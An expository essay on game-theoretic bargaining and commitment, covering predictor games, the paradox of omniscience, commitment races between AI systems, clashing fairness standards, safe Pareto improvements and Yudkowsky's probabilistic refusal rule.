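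Finland's refusal also hurt the Soviet Union, which lost perhaps 127,000 soldiers. Sechser suggests that Stalin might have asked for less if he had foreseen this. A weak state's readiness to fight can protect it mainly by leading the strong state to demand less, but the strong state has to know about it before making the demand. The Finns were willing to fight, but Stalin didn't believe that fighting them would bring heavy losses, and both sides suffered as a result.

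Reputation gives A a reason to stand firm too. If B refuses and A does nothing, other states will be more likely to refuse A's next demand. A may fight over an island that isn't worth a war, for the same reason that B fights a war it expects to lose. Sechser's models leave out A's reputation. Some logical decision theorists recommend a policy of ignoring threats, so that nobody gains by making them. This protects B only if A learns of the policy before committing to a policy of its own.

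## Playing against a perfect predictor

Finland's readiness to fight didn't deter Stalin from invading in 1939, because he failed to foresee how heavy his losses would be. A perfect predictor would have foreseen them. If A can foresee everything B will do, B doesn't have to convince A of anything, and in some games B can use A's foresight to take almost the whole prize.

### Writing down a number

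Vladimir Slepnev described such a game in 2011. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use it to show a weakness in updateless decision theory, one of the logical decision theories. A human, B, plays against an agent, A, that follows this theory and can simulate B completely. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote, in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing.

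The human doesn't quite know how A works but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. If the human decides to write 9, A will foresee this and write 1, because $1 is better than nothing. So the human writes 9 and gets $9, and A gets $1. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that more predictive power can harm an agent. They compare the human's position to a first-mover advantage, or an "epistemic high ground".

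A is at a disadvantage because it works out B's number first and then treats it as fixed. If B writes n, A does best to write 10 − n, so B in effect chooses the division. B should write 9 rather than 10, because against a 10 A would get nothing whatever it wrote, and so would have no reason to write 0.

B's predictability works as a commitment. Schelling's house buyer needed an enforceable bet, but B doesn't, because A knows what B will write without being told. B can't secretly back down, because if B were going to write 1, A would have foreseen that and written 9.

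In *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online discussion of the game, one participant objected that the human makes a move but never a binding commitment. Another replied that the effect on the game is the same, because A no longer has to consider that B might write something lower. A third pointed out that B could get the same result without any prediction, by showing A the 9 and leaving the room before A wrote anything.

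If A makes its prediction before B writes, B's number can't affect A's. Under causal decision theory, B should write 9 if A has probably written 1, and 5 if A has probably written 5, but the theory doesn't settle which is more likely. The human's argument instead relies on A's prediction depending on B's choice, as it does in logical decision theories. A therefore loses to someone who reasons much as A's own theory recommends.

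Foresight hurts A in this game only when B knows about it and takes advantage of it. If a timid B were going to write 3, A would foresee this and write 7.

### When the predictor can be wrong

Suppose that when B writes 9, A foresees it and writes 1 with probability p, and otherwise writes 5. B gets 9p on average by demanding 9. By demanding 5, B gets 5 for certain, so demanding 9 is better only if

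9p > 5, or p > 5/9.

A therefore has to yield only about 56 per cent of the time for B to do better on average with the large demand. The online discussion works through a smaller version with numbers from 0 to 3, where B demands either 2 or 1. In that version, B does better on average by demanding 2 if A foresees it more than half the time.

A also has to decide whether to trust its own prediction. Suppose A thinks that B has written 9 with probability r and 5 otherwise. A gets 1 for certain by writing 1, and 5(1 − r) on average by writing 5, so it should yield only if r is above 0.8. The same calculation for other demands gives these thresholds:

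| B's demand | How often A must yield for B to prefer this to 5 | How sure of the demand A must be to yield |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 20% |
| 7 | 71% | 40% |
| 8 | 63% | 60% |
| 9 | 56% | 80% |

If A is never more than 75 per cent sure of B's number, it will write 5 when it suspects a 9, and a B that knows this has no reason to write 9. Poorer foresight protects A from the most extreme demand. But A would still yield if it were 75 per cent sure that B had written 8, so moderate errors lower the most that B can ask for without bringing back an even split.

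### Chicken with an omniscient opponent

The idea is older than Slepnev's game. Brams (2007), in *Superior Beings*, a book first published in 1983, uses game theory to ask how a being with supernatural powers would act differently from a human. One of its examples is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve or drive on. If 4 is a player's best outcome and 1 is its worst, the results are as follows, with A's listed first:

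| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A drives on | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If A is omniscient and B knows it, B can decide to drive on. A foresees this and has to choose between swerving, its second-worst outcome, and crashing, its worst. A swerves, and B gets its best outcome. Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience.

The result depends on A having something to lose. If A could survive the crash unhurt, it would have no reason to swerve. Gizmodo's *Why an omniscient foe will always lose a game of chicken* describes the game played in space shuttles against an alien that knows everything but can still die.

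There are 78 structurally distinct games in which two players have two choices each and rank the four outcomes without ties. In a chapter of the book, *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, Brams finds that Chicken and five others are vulnerable to the paradox. In these six games, B gets its best outcome at A's expense, and can be sure of it only because A is omniscient and B knows this. In two more, B can force an outcome that is only its second best, although another outcome would be better for both. So perfect foresight is a handicap of this kind in only a small minority of the games, though that doesn't show how often people face them. Brams also suggests thinking of the loss as what the omniscient player gives up in exchange for information about the future.

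### Can a rock win at Chicken?

If the human wins by being predictable, perhaps B doesn't need to think at all. A participant in the online discussion claimed that a rock resting on the accelerator would defeat any intelligent opponent at Chicken. A knows that the car with the rock won't swerve, so A has to swerve to avoid a crash.

Others objected that the rock wins because it has nothing to lose, not because it is stupid. A rock doesn't want anything, so it can't really win. If the rock did win, then gravity would also win a game against everyone who decides not to jump off a roof. The participant who proposed the example replied that one could equally describe the rock as a player with the usual preferences and no ability to act on them, since it would behave the same way.

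This is partly a dispute about what "win" means, but the objection matters for B. The rock gains nothing when A swerves. B benefits from refusing to swerve without thinking only if it keeps its human preferences and still behaves like the rock when a crash is coming. That is as hard as any other commitment, unless B is naturally stubborn, slow to react or prone to panic. The human in the number game does think, but only once, to conclude that there is no need to think further about A's answer.

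### A population of players who always demand 9

Players who always demand 9 do well only while others yield to them. *Funk-tunul's Legacy; Or, The Legend of the Extortion War*, a story with a mathematical model behind it, describes a population in which random pairs play the number game. Those who earn more leave more descendants. At first everyone reasons causally, and each pair settles on 5:5. Then "9-bots" arrive, which write 9 against everyone. The others recognize them and write 1.

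If a share c of the population consists of causal reasoners, each of them earns 5c + (1 − c) on average, from 5 units with each other and 1 with a 9-bot. A 9-bot earns 9c, because two 9-bots get nothing when they meet. The 9-bots therefore spread until

5c + (1 − c) = 9c, which gives c = 1/5.

At that point four fifths of the population are 9-bots, and everyone earns 1.8 on average, compared with 5 before the 9-bots arrived. The 9-bots gained at first but end up earning less than the people they displaced used to earn.

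If nobody wrote 1, the 9-bots would earn nothing and die out. But a player who refuses gives up 1 unit at each meeting with a 9-bot, while the benefit goes to everyone. If refusers write 5 against everybody, they earn the same as yielders from the rest of the population, so the loss to 9-bots leaves them behind overall. Yielders therefore leave more descendants than refusers and keep the 9-bots alive. According to the author's note on the story, the assumptions don't produce the intended result, in which the wiser players stop giving in.

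Anticipating others can also be an advantage in a population. In Young's 1993 bargaining model, people meet repeatedly and each chooses the best reply to what others have recently done. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, added players who predict how an ordinary player would reply to recent play, then choose the best reply to the predicted move.

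Sáez-Martí and Weibull found that this cleverness helps in some cases. But if everyone is, statistically, equally well informed about past play, the Nash bargaining solution (5:5 for two similar groups) remains the only long-run outcome as random changes in behaviour become very rare. Unlike the human in Slepnev's game, the ordinary players in this model respond to past demands and don't exploit a particular opponent's ability to outguess them.

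### Agent simulates predictor

Gary Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem in which greater computing power does harm even though nobody is bargaining. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

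In the usual version, the predictor is far more powerful than the agent. Drescher reverses this, so the agent can simulate the predictor but not the other way around. The predictor can still reason that the agent will work out the prediction and then take both boxes, because their contents will already be fixed and taking both gives the agent $1,000 more. The predictor therefore leaves the closed box empty, and the agent takes both and gets only $1,000.

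The agent's mistake resembles A's in the number game. The stronger party finds out what the weaker one has decided, treats it as fixed and chooses the best reply. The weaker party can't follow the stronger one's reasoning in detail, but can predict its conclusion with a short argument. Drescher's predictor, however, gains nothing from the agent's loss. This suggests that the loss comes from how the stronger party uses its knowledge, and that an opponent's greed only makes it larger.

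### Changing the game

One participant in the online discussion concluded that if there is a God, he doesn't play Chicken, and if someone challenges him, he refuses or changes the game. But refusing to play helps A only if it has a better alternative. In the number game, A gets 1 by yielding and presumably nothing by staying away. If A had an alternative worth 3, it could leave whenever it foresaw a demand above 7, so B would have to demand 7 or less. A human or machine that is good at predicting may have no such alternative.

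A could also hide its foresight, since the human writes 9 only because of A's reputation for foresight. A human who knew nothing about A might write 5 or even 4, and A could then take 5 or 6. This works until people notice that A's number and theirs always add up to 10.

Brams proposes different rules, which he calls the theory of moves. The players' first choices only determine where they start, and afterwards they can take turns changing course. Suppose B is driving on and A has swerved. B's victory would be only temporary, because A can turn back onto a collision course, which puts both at their worst outcome. B then does better to swerve, and A stops because it has reached its best outcome. If both have swerved, neither wants to be the first to change course. If A did, B would turn back too, A would have to swerve again, and A would end up with its third-best outcome instead of its second-best.

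Under these rules, mutual swerving is stable and A no longer loses because of its omniscience. But the players must be able to pass through the worst outcome and carry on. That may be possible in a diplomatic crisis, but not after a head-on crash, and in Slepnev's game the players can't change their numbers once they have written them. The remedy also requires B to decide each move when it comes. If B can resolve beforehand never to swerve, A will foresee this and have no reason to turn back.

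Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, disputes that Brams has resolved the paradox, arguing that it has no resolution in normal games and that divine properties other than omniscience can also be liabilities in them. Brams himself describes a second paradox, affecting six games, in which the right to keep moving may not rescue the omniscient player.

### Declining to look

If A chose its number without predicting B's, B could no longer make A write 1 by writing 9. B would have to guess what A would write, as in an ordinary game of simultaneous demands, and might settle for 5. Not predicting would protect A in the same way that being unable to receive messages protects someone from threats.

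However, B has to know that A hasn't looked. If B still believes that A will foresee its number, B writes 9, A writes 5, and both get nothing. It is hard to see how A could convince B that it isn't using its ability to predict. A also has a reason to look once B has decided, because if B has written 9, A can write 1 and get $1 instead of nothing. And if B was going to write 4, A loses the extra $1 it could have taken by looking.

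It is unclear what not looking would involve for an agent that predicts by reasoning. While deciding whether to predict B, A may come across the short argument that B will write 9, and it can't then forget the conclusion. To avoid this, A has to stop thinking before it reaches that conclusion, but not so early that it chooses badly.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes something similar for Drescher's problem. The agent chooses its policy early in its reasoning, before it can work out what the predictor will do. At that point it can still believe that the prediction will match its policy, so it chooses to take only the closed box. It sticks to this choice when it later becomes able to work out the prediction, and so gets the million dollars. But the paper calls the method "just a dirty trick" that provides no insight. The method doesn't explain why a reasoner should trust a decision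 it made when it knew less.

### A policy of not yielding

A could instead keep its foresight and decide never to reward a demand for 9. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the general idea with a blackmail case. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost both the researcher and a wealthy artificial agent at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher can predict the agent perfectly and will release the virus only when confident that the agent will pay.

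Once the researcher releases the virus, the agent saves at least $50 million by paying, so it should pay according to causal decision theory. But if the researcher predicts accurately, an agent whose policy is never to pay loses nothing by it, because the researcher will foresee the refusal and not release the virus.

In the number game, the equivalent policy for A is to write 5 whatever it foresees. If B knows this, B can expect nothing from writing 9 and $5 from writing 5, so the human's argument fails at the claim that A will write 1. Being able to predict B doesn't hurt A here, because A doesn't change its answer in response to the prediction.

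Updateless decision theory is supposed to choose policies in this way, yet A writes 1 in Slepnev's game. Soares and Fallenstein describe a formal version of the theory in which the agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and looks for a policy it can prove will lead to each. Because A can simulate the human, it can prove that the human writes 9. It then finds that writing 1 will get it $1 and that any other number will get it nothing.

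Whether this is a mistake depends on why the human writes 9. If the human would write 9 against any opponent, A can do no better than take the $1. But if the human writes 9 because they have understood that A yields to whatever it foresees, they would have written a different number against a less yielding A. In that case A loses $4 because it is disposed to yield, and its search for proofs doesn't reveal this. Soares and Fallenstein credit the human with correct abstract reasoning about A's algorithm, which supports the second reading. But the human has only heard that A predicts well, and would presumably have heard the same about an A that never yields.

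A may have to deal with both kinds of people. Suppose that a fraction f of its opponents always write 9, and that the rest find out A's policy and reply to it as best they can. If A always yields, everyone writes 9 and A gets $1 each time. If A always writes 5, it gets nothing from the stubborn opponents and $5 from the others, which averages

5(1 − f).

This is more than $1 as long as fewer than four fifths of its opponents are stubborn. An A that plays often enough to become known for refusing collects the benefit itself, unlike a single refuser in the population of 9-bots.

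A perfect predictor might try to do better by yielding only to opponents who would write 9 regardless. It would get $1 from each of them and $5 from everyone else. But then any opponent who managed to become that stubborn would get $9 instead of $5. To discourage this, the predictor has to refuse even people it knows will never back down, and give up the $1 it could have had from each.

B also has to learn A's policy before choosing. A human who has heard about A's foresight but not about its policy will still write 9, and both will get nothing. A's ability to predict B doesn't help, because it doesn't tell B what A's policy is.

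The argument also doesn't require A to stop at 5. One participant in the online discussion asked why A doesn't modify itself to write 9 every time. If B learned of this and gave its best reply, B would write 1, and A would have used the human's own method against the human. But B could also resolve to write 9 whatever A's policy is, and A, as a perfect predictor, would know that B meant it. A would then have to choose between taking $1 and keeping a policy that pays it nothing, unless it had adopted the policy without first considering what B would do.

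## Two parties who both commit first

In Slepnev's number game, either player might get 9 by settling on it without first considering what the other will do, but if both do this, both get nothing.

Suppose A and B can divide 10 units, and each can bind itself to demand 9 before it learns whether the other has done the same. If only one of them commits, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. If neither commits, they bargain and get 5 each. If both commit, both get 0. Let q be the chance, in A's view, that B commits. A gets 9(1 − q) on average by committing and 5(1 − q) + q by not committing, so it should commit if

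9(1 − q) > 5(1 − q) + q, or q < 0.8.

A should therefore commit unless it is at least 80 per cent sure that B will, and B can reason the same way. If each puts the chance at 50 per cent, both commit and both get nothing. In the only equilibrium where both follow the same strategy, each commits 80 per cent of the time, so both commit in 64 per cent of cases. Each then gets 1.8 units on average, the same as in the population of 9-bots. If neither could commit, each would get 5 units.

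### What "first" means

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes how this can happen between consequentialists, by which he means agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how they came to face their options. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to a credible threat, even from someone who created the danger to profit from it. Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards, and concludes that whichever commits first can largely control the other.

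Concern for reputation usually keeps such agents from giving in, as it may for weak states, but they can still give in when the stakes are high enough or when few others will find out.

For Kokotajlo, whether a party commits first depends on whether it had learned of the other's commitment when it made its own, not on clock time. If A commits in January, and B commits in June without having heard anything about A, both have committed first and neither has influenced the other. In the number game, the human is first even if they write 9 an hour after the predictor writes 1, because the predictor worked out the 9 before choosing.

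Two parties can also both commit first even when they are watching each other. DiGiovanni gives an example in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems. In the example, two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in this demand before either learns of the other's commitment.

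The race also gives each party a reason to commit before it has thought enough. Kokotajlo compares it to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game and take the larger share of a growing pot. Both would gain by letting the pot grow, but each would rather end the game just before the other does. Similarly, both parties would gain by learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing while the other is still learning.

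Early commitments can be foolish. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Kokotajlo asks how badly this would have gone if she could have made any threat credible. He once resolved to follow updateless decision theory from then on, which he regards as something like making many commitments at once, and was later glad that he hadn't been able to bind himself.

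### Two standards of fairness

Both parties may believe they are only defending themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to resist and punish bullies. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, an alternative proposed in 1975. When the two systems meet many years later, their commitments lead to all-out war.

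Suppose, for example, that A and B can agree on an arrangement worth 8 to A and 6 to B, written (8,6), or on one that gives 10 to either of them and nothing to the other. If they don't agree, they get (0,0). They can also use lotteries to mix these outcomes, so their possible payoffs fill a four-sided region with corners at (0,0), (0,10), (8,6) and (10,0).

The Nash solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains. Along the edge from (0,10) to (8,6), B gets 10 − x/2 when A gets x, and the product x(10 − x/2) rises until x = 8. Along the edge from (8,6) to (10,0), B gets 30 − 3x and the product falls. The Nash solution is therefore (8,6), where the product is 48.

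To find the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, one starts with the most that each party could gain without leaving the other below its disagreement payoff. Each then gets the same fraction of its own maximum, and this fraction should be as large as possible. Here both maximums are 10, so the parties get equal amounts:

x = 10 − x/2, which gives x = 6.67.

The solution is about (6.7, 6.7). Both methods give an even split when two parties divide a fixed sum of money and care only about their own share. They differ here because the possible outcomes are not symmetric between A and B. Starting from B's best outcome, A gains two units for each unit B gives up until they reach (8,6). After that, B must give up three units for A to gain one.

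More thought does not obviously settle which standard is right. Suppose that no arrangement could give B more than 6. The Nash solution would still be (8,6), but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would be about (8.3, 5). The possibility of getting 10 therefore raises B's payoff from 5 to 6.7 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution but leaves the Nash solution unchanged. A can say that this possibility is irrelevant because nobody proposes to give B 10. B can reply that it should gain something when its prospects improve so much.

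If A has bound itself to accept no less than 8, and B no less than 6.7, they can't agree, because B can have at most 6 when A has 8, so both get nothing. A has given up 6.7 units by holding out for another 1.3, and B has given up 6 by holding out for another 0.7. If each had instead adopted the standard that favours the other, A would have asked for 6.7 and B for 6, and an agreement could have met both demands.

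Either party would hesitate to take this risk if it took the other standard of fairness seriously. Suppose each gets what it asks for whenever the two demands are compatible. A should then insist on 8 only if it thinks B is at least 83 per cent likely to ask for just 6. B should insist on 6.7 only if it is at least 90 per cent sure that A will ask for no more than 6.7. The clash therefore requires at least one of them to be overconfident or to have committed before considering that a reasonable opponent might see fairness differently.

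Kokotajlo argues that an advanced AI system could make this mistake even though we can see the problem coming, because the pressure to commit early could lead it to commit before it is as wise as we are, at least in the relevant ways.

### Would greater ability end the race?

Some logical decision theorists think that only foolish agents get into commitment races. They argue that capable agents would converge on some fair rule and refuse any demand for more than it allows, so nobody would gain by committing early.

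DiGiovanni (2023) argues that even advanced AI systems might fail to agree on what is fair. He distinguishes bargaining from collective action problems such as the prisoner's dilemma, where the parties need only find a way to reach an outcome they both want. Greater ability should help them do that. In bargaining, each party prefers a different efficient outcome (one where neither can gain unless the other loses), so each is an obstacle to the other. A technology that helps A hold out for 8 can also help B hold out for 6.7.

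A fair rule protects A from a clash only if B adopts a similar rule or adjusts its demand to A's. DiGiovanni doubts that capable agents would reliably adopt similar rules. Two agents can accept the same decision theory but describe a bargaining problem differently, notice different evidence about each other, or take different shortcuts in calculations too large to do in full. They may also have learned to bargain against different opponents, and what works best depends on the opponent. And they may have to make important decisions before they reach their full ability.

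It is also unclear why B should adjust its demand to A's rule. A refuses to adjust its demand to B's because it doesn't want to be exploited, and B may refuse for the same reason. If both ignore what the other has committed to, they are back to making simultaneous demands. Each will demand a lot if it expects the other to yield, and both may expect that at the same time.

DiGiovanni doesn't expect most capable agents to make extreme demands, because more opponents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. He thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but that their intelligence doesn't guarantee it, and he seems to be right about that. People who play the ultimatum game seem to agree about what is fair because they share habits rather than because they reason carefully. Two agents with different histories might not share those habits.

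Kokotajlo gives several reasons why people's usual restraint might not carry over to AI systems. An AI system could make a lifelong commitment by altering its own code, and others could verify this more easily than a person's resolve. Some AI systems might be harder to retaliate against than people are, or might not expect to meet others who will bully them if they seem weak. He adds that people do sometimes fight ruinous wars, especially where no authority stands above them. But he calls his claims vaguely stated and weakly held, and he is not certain the problem is a big one.

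### An easy solution and its flaw

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), makes a more detailed case for optimism. In its opening story, people simulate alternative histories and find one containing a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips. It tells whoever is watching that another superintelligence like it elsewhere will eventually simulate them and torture them unless they make paperclips. The author thinks that before running the simulation, the people should have bound themselves never to give in, because the superintelligence would then have gained nothing by threatening them.

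The superintelligence can bind itself too, so the argument also needs a reason why the two commitments wouldn't clash. Part of the answer is that neither party needs to hurry. Each can think for as long as it likes until it simulates the other and reads the other's commitment, which is the main deadline. The other part is that commitments can include a milder punishment than destroying everything.

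Suppose each party commits to taking 51 per cent of a pie. Each also commits to destroying whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51. If L is the percentage that each is left with,

L = 49 − 0.5(51 − L), which gives L = 47.

Compared with an even split, each loses 3 points instead of 50. The extra punishment is necessary because without it a party could demand 70 per cent at no risk. It would get 70 if the other had asked for 30, and would still get 49 if the other had asked for 51. With the punishment, if one party demands 70 and the other 51, the first gets 28 per cent and the second gets 9.

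The losses grow quickly as the demands rise. Under the same rule, two demands for 55 per cent leave each party with 35, two demands for 60 leave each with 20, and two demands for two thirds leave nothing. The method therefore works well only if both parties guess nearly the same fair division. The author expects superintelligences to do this, but that is close to assuming that the problem of different standards won't arise. (Another way to soften a clash is to refuse unfair offers only with a certain probability.)

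In a note of 13 April, the author acknowledged that a party might accidentally imagine the other too accurately while still deciding what to commit to, and put the chance that the solution works at 75 per cent. By 16 April, the author had found a possibly fatal flaw.

Suppose that A refuses all unfair demands but is considering an exception for opponents that committed to an unfair demand before they could know about the exception. By giving in to these opponents, A would get 1 unit instead of nothing. The exception also doesn't seem to tempt anyone to make unfair demands, because it excludes anyone it could have influenced. But if A and others like it all reason this way, opponents that blindly commit to 9 will get 9, so the race to commit first rewards parties that commit without understanding why it works.

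One participant in the discussion under the post argued that refusing an unbending opponent still punishes whoever decided to make it unbending. If agents often made themselves like rocks to get better deals, others would learn to suspect every rock and refuse it. The author thought this might be right. But it works only if the earlier decision-maker foresees the refusal, even if it is too simple to simulate the party that will refuse. In the final version, the author claims only that the milder punishment might keep a small overlap between two demands from ending in disaster.

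### Conditional commitments

A party can make its commitment depend on the other's. In the prisoner's dilemma, A can write a program that cooperates if and only if B has committed to the same program. If B does so, both cooperate. B can't gain by switching to a program that defects, because A's program would read the new code and defect as well. Agents that follow causal decision theory can use this method too, since each party's choice of program affects what the other's program does.

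The method assumes that each party can verify the other's program and that both know which outcome they are aiming for, but in bargaining they may aim for different outcomes. If A's program rejects anything worse for A than an even split, and B's program rejects anything worse for B than a split slightly in B's favour, both parties get nothing even though their programs work as intended.

A could avoid this by making its commitment conditional. It might demand 6 of the 10 units unless B has already made an incompatible commitment, in which case A will take whatever B leaves. This prevents a clash, but it also gives B a reason to demand more, because B knows it can get 9 units by committing to 9. DiGiovanni points out that each AI system might foresee this and keep its commitment unconditional.

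### Conditional disclosure

Parties can also clash because one knows something the other doesn't. Suppose they can fight over 10 units, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each of them 2. A has a secret weapon that gives it a 70 per cent chance of winning, so it expects 7 − 2 = 5 units from a war. B doesn't know about the weapon and puts A's chance at 20 per cent, so B expects 8 − 2 = 6. Together they expect 11 units when there are only 10 to divide, so any division would give at least one of them less than it expects from war.

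If B knew the truth, it would expect only 1 unit from a war, and any division that gave A between 5 and 9 units would be better for both than fighting. A could show B the weapon, but B might then copy it or build a defence. Under conditional disclosure, A reveals the weapon only if B has first bound itself not to do either. B might also set a condition, such as requiring A to disclose the rest of its arsenal.

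For this to work, A must be able to prove that the weapon exists, B must be able to bind itself before it knows what it will learn, and A must be able to check that B has bound itself. These conditions are hard for states to meet but might be easier for programs that can read each other's code. Even then, A and B have to choose a division between 5 and 9, so disclosure removes B's false optimism but not the commitment race.

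B may also prefer not to find out how it would fare in a war. If it learns that it would get only 1 unit, A may be able to push it down to little more than that. DiGiovanni notes that agents might rely on coarse information about each other because they fear that others will exploit them if they use detailed information.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Safe Pareto improvements are changes to how the parties negotiate that make them all better off whatever strategies they started with. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea for people who send representatives to play a game for them and don't know how the representatives will play. The people can tell their representatives to play an altered game, chosen so that both sides do at least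 as well as they would have in the original.

Two parties could replace a real war with a simulated one. Suppose A and B are in dispute over 10 units, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each side 3 units. A can expect 3 units from fighting and B can expect 1. If they agreed to abide by the result of a simulation that cost nothing, A could expect 6 and B 4.

But this would change how they bargain. B would have accepted an offer of 2 to avoid a real war, but it would refuse 2 if the simulation was worth 4. A would then lose much of its bargaining power, so it might not agree to the simulation. To make the change safe, B must keep bargaining as though it would lose 3 by fighting. It then accepts 2 exactly when it would have before, and they use the simulation only when they would otherwise have fought. DiGiovanni's agenda mentions single combat as a possible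 historical precedent, along with "counting coup", a practice among Native Americans of the Great Plains in which a warrior won honour by touching an enemy rather than killing him.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) develops a more general version with commitments that others can verify after the fact. The parties first agree how each outcome of a token game will translate into an outcome of the real game, then play the token game to settle their dispute.

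Another approach is to give threats a harmless target, which DiGiovanni calls a surrogate goal. Suppose A threatens to spend 1 unit to destroy 3 units' worth of B's property. B could change its preferences so that it is just as likely to give in if A instead threatens to erase a meaningless file, which A could do for 0.9 units. A then does better by threatening the file. If B refuses and A carries out the threat, B keeps its property and A saves 0.1 units. B gives in as often as before, so A has almost no new reason to demand more.

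The parties can also keep their original demands but write programs that renegotiate when those demands clash. In DiGiovanni's example, A and B are deciding what values to give a future AI system. A demands a 50 per cent share, while B demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. If both have renegotiation programs, their demands still clash, but each then proposes that they fight for control without doomsday devices. Because the proposals match, they do that instead.

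*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) gives conditions under which each party would choose to use such a program and a clash would leave neither worse off than if it had given in completely. The value of this guarantee depends on what would happen without it. If giving in completely is worth 0 and a war would have left both parties at −5, each gains 5. If they would have failed to agree and got 0 each, the guarantee adds nothing.

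In the clash between the two standards of fairness, the guarantee is no better than disagreement, because some available outcomes give one party everything and complete surrender is therefore worth 0. The parties might still agree on something better by renegotiating, but nothing ensures that they will. So this guarantee protects better against the damage done by threats than against the loss of a deal. It would be worth a lot if (8, 6) and (6.7, 6.7) were the only efficient outcomes available, since A would then get at least 6.7, its payoff from accepting B's standard, and B would get at least 6.

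### Why a party might decline

Even when a safe Pareto improvement would make everyone better off, a party may not want to take part. It might fear that others will demand more once conflict would harm them less, much as people may take more risks once they have insurance. DiGiovanni proposes that a party take part only if the other's demands are the same as they would have been if the party had stayed out. He calls this condition participation independence.

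Some researchers think participation independence isn't enough. Suppose B demands 60 per cent whether or not A takes part, but only because it hopes that A will. If B had known beforehand that A would stay out, it would have demanded 50 per cent. B passes this test, but the prospect of a safer conflict has still led it to demand more. DiGiovanni calls the stricter requirement foreknowledge independence and says the argument for it is less clear.

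A party might also stay out to look aggressive, an obstacle that the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page mentions. Or the parties might prefer different improvements. If A wants to simulate a war and B wants to toss a coin, for example, they have a new bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and Clifton address this by letting each program offer a set of acceptable outcomes instead of just one.

Their result assumes that the parties commit independently, so it doesn't directly cover cases where one party announces its commitment early to influence the other. It also assumes that each party can verify how the other's program would have responded to different commitments, which is harder than checking what the program actually did. DiGiovanni acknowledges that one of the algorithms in the paper offers its fallback unconditionally and so can be exploited. He thinks the fix is straightforward but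 hasn't confirmed it.

He expects AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that they or their developers could accidentally prevent this. For example, developers might forbid a system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the group has begun testing whether current models make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements, but it has few people to do the work.

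These methods are harder to use when one party is far more capable. If A can read B's program but B can't understand A's, A can check B's promises while B has to take A's on trust. Surrogate goals may be an exception, because B, the party facing the threat, changes its own goal and A only has to verify the change. A weak AI system might be able to do this, though a human probably couldn't choose to care about a meaningless file as much as a house. Even if it works, B loses less when it refuses, but it gives in to A's demands as often as before and doesn't get a better deal.

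## Refusing unfair offers with a set probability

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a rule that, unlike a surrogate goal, is meant to get B a better offer. To use it, B needs an idea of what is fair, a way of making random choices, and an opponent that knows how B will respond. B doesn't have to outthink A or read A's program.

### Why B shouldn't accept everything

Suppose A proposes how to divide 12 units, in whole units, and can work out how B would answer every offer. If B follows causal decision theory, it gets only 1 unit.

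If B follows a logical decision theory and A follows causal decision theory, the result is reversed. B's best policy is to refuse anything below 11, so A offers 11, just as the predictor in Slepnev's number game yields to a human who writes 9.

If both follow a logical decision theory, neither result is stable. A shouldn't give 11 to anyone who insists on it, because then every responder would insist, and B shouldn't accept 1, because then every proposer would offer 1. But the theory doesn't determine where they should settle. If it amounts to "do what you would have committed to do", they face the commitment race again. Yudkowsky's rule is an informal answer, and nobody seems to have derived it from the theory.

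B could refuse every offer below 6. But if A sincerely believes it deserves slightly more than half and won't offer 6, both get nothing.

### From the 2013 proposal to *planecrash*

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) looked for a less wasteful response. He imagined two programs that can read each other's code and play the prisoner's dilemma four times. In each round, each program gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Over the four rounds, each gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

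Suppose A offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, provided that B cooperates in all four. A would get 14 and B would get 9. That is better for B than 8, but Yudkowsky thinks B should refuse, because otherwise every program that can read B's code will offer it only this bargain.

Suppose A honestly thinks the fair result is 13 for itself and 11 for B. If B gives in, it rewards A for having a skewed idea of fairness. But B can safely accept a bargain that gives A 11 and B 10. A gets less than the 12 it would have had by agreeing with B, and both do better than 8. Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other party also does worse than it would under the fair one.

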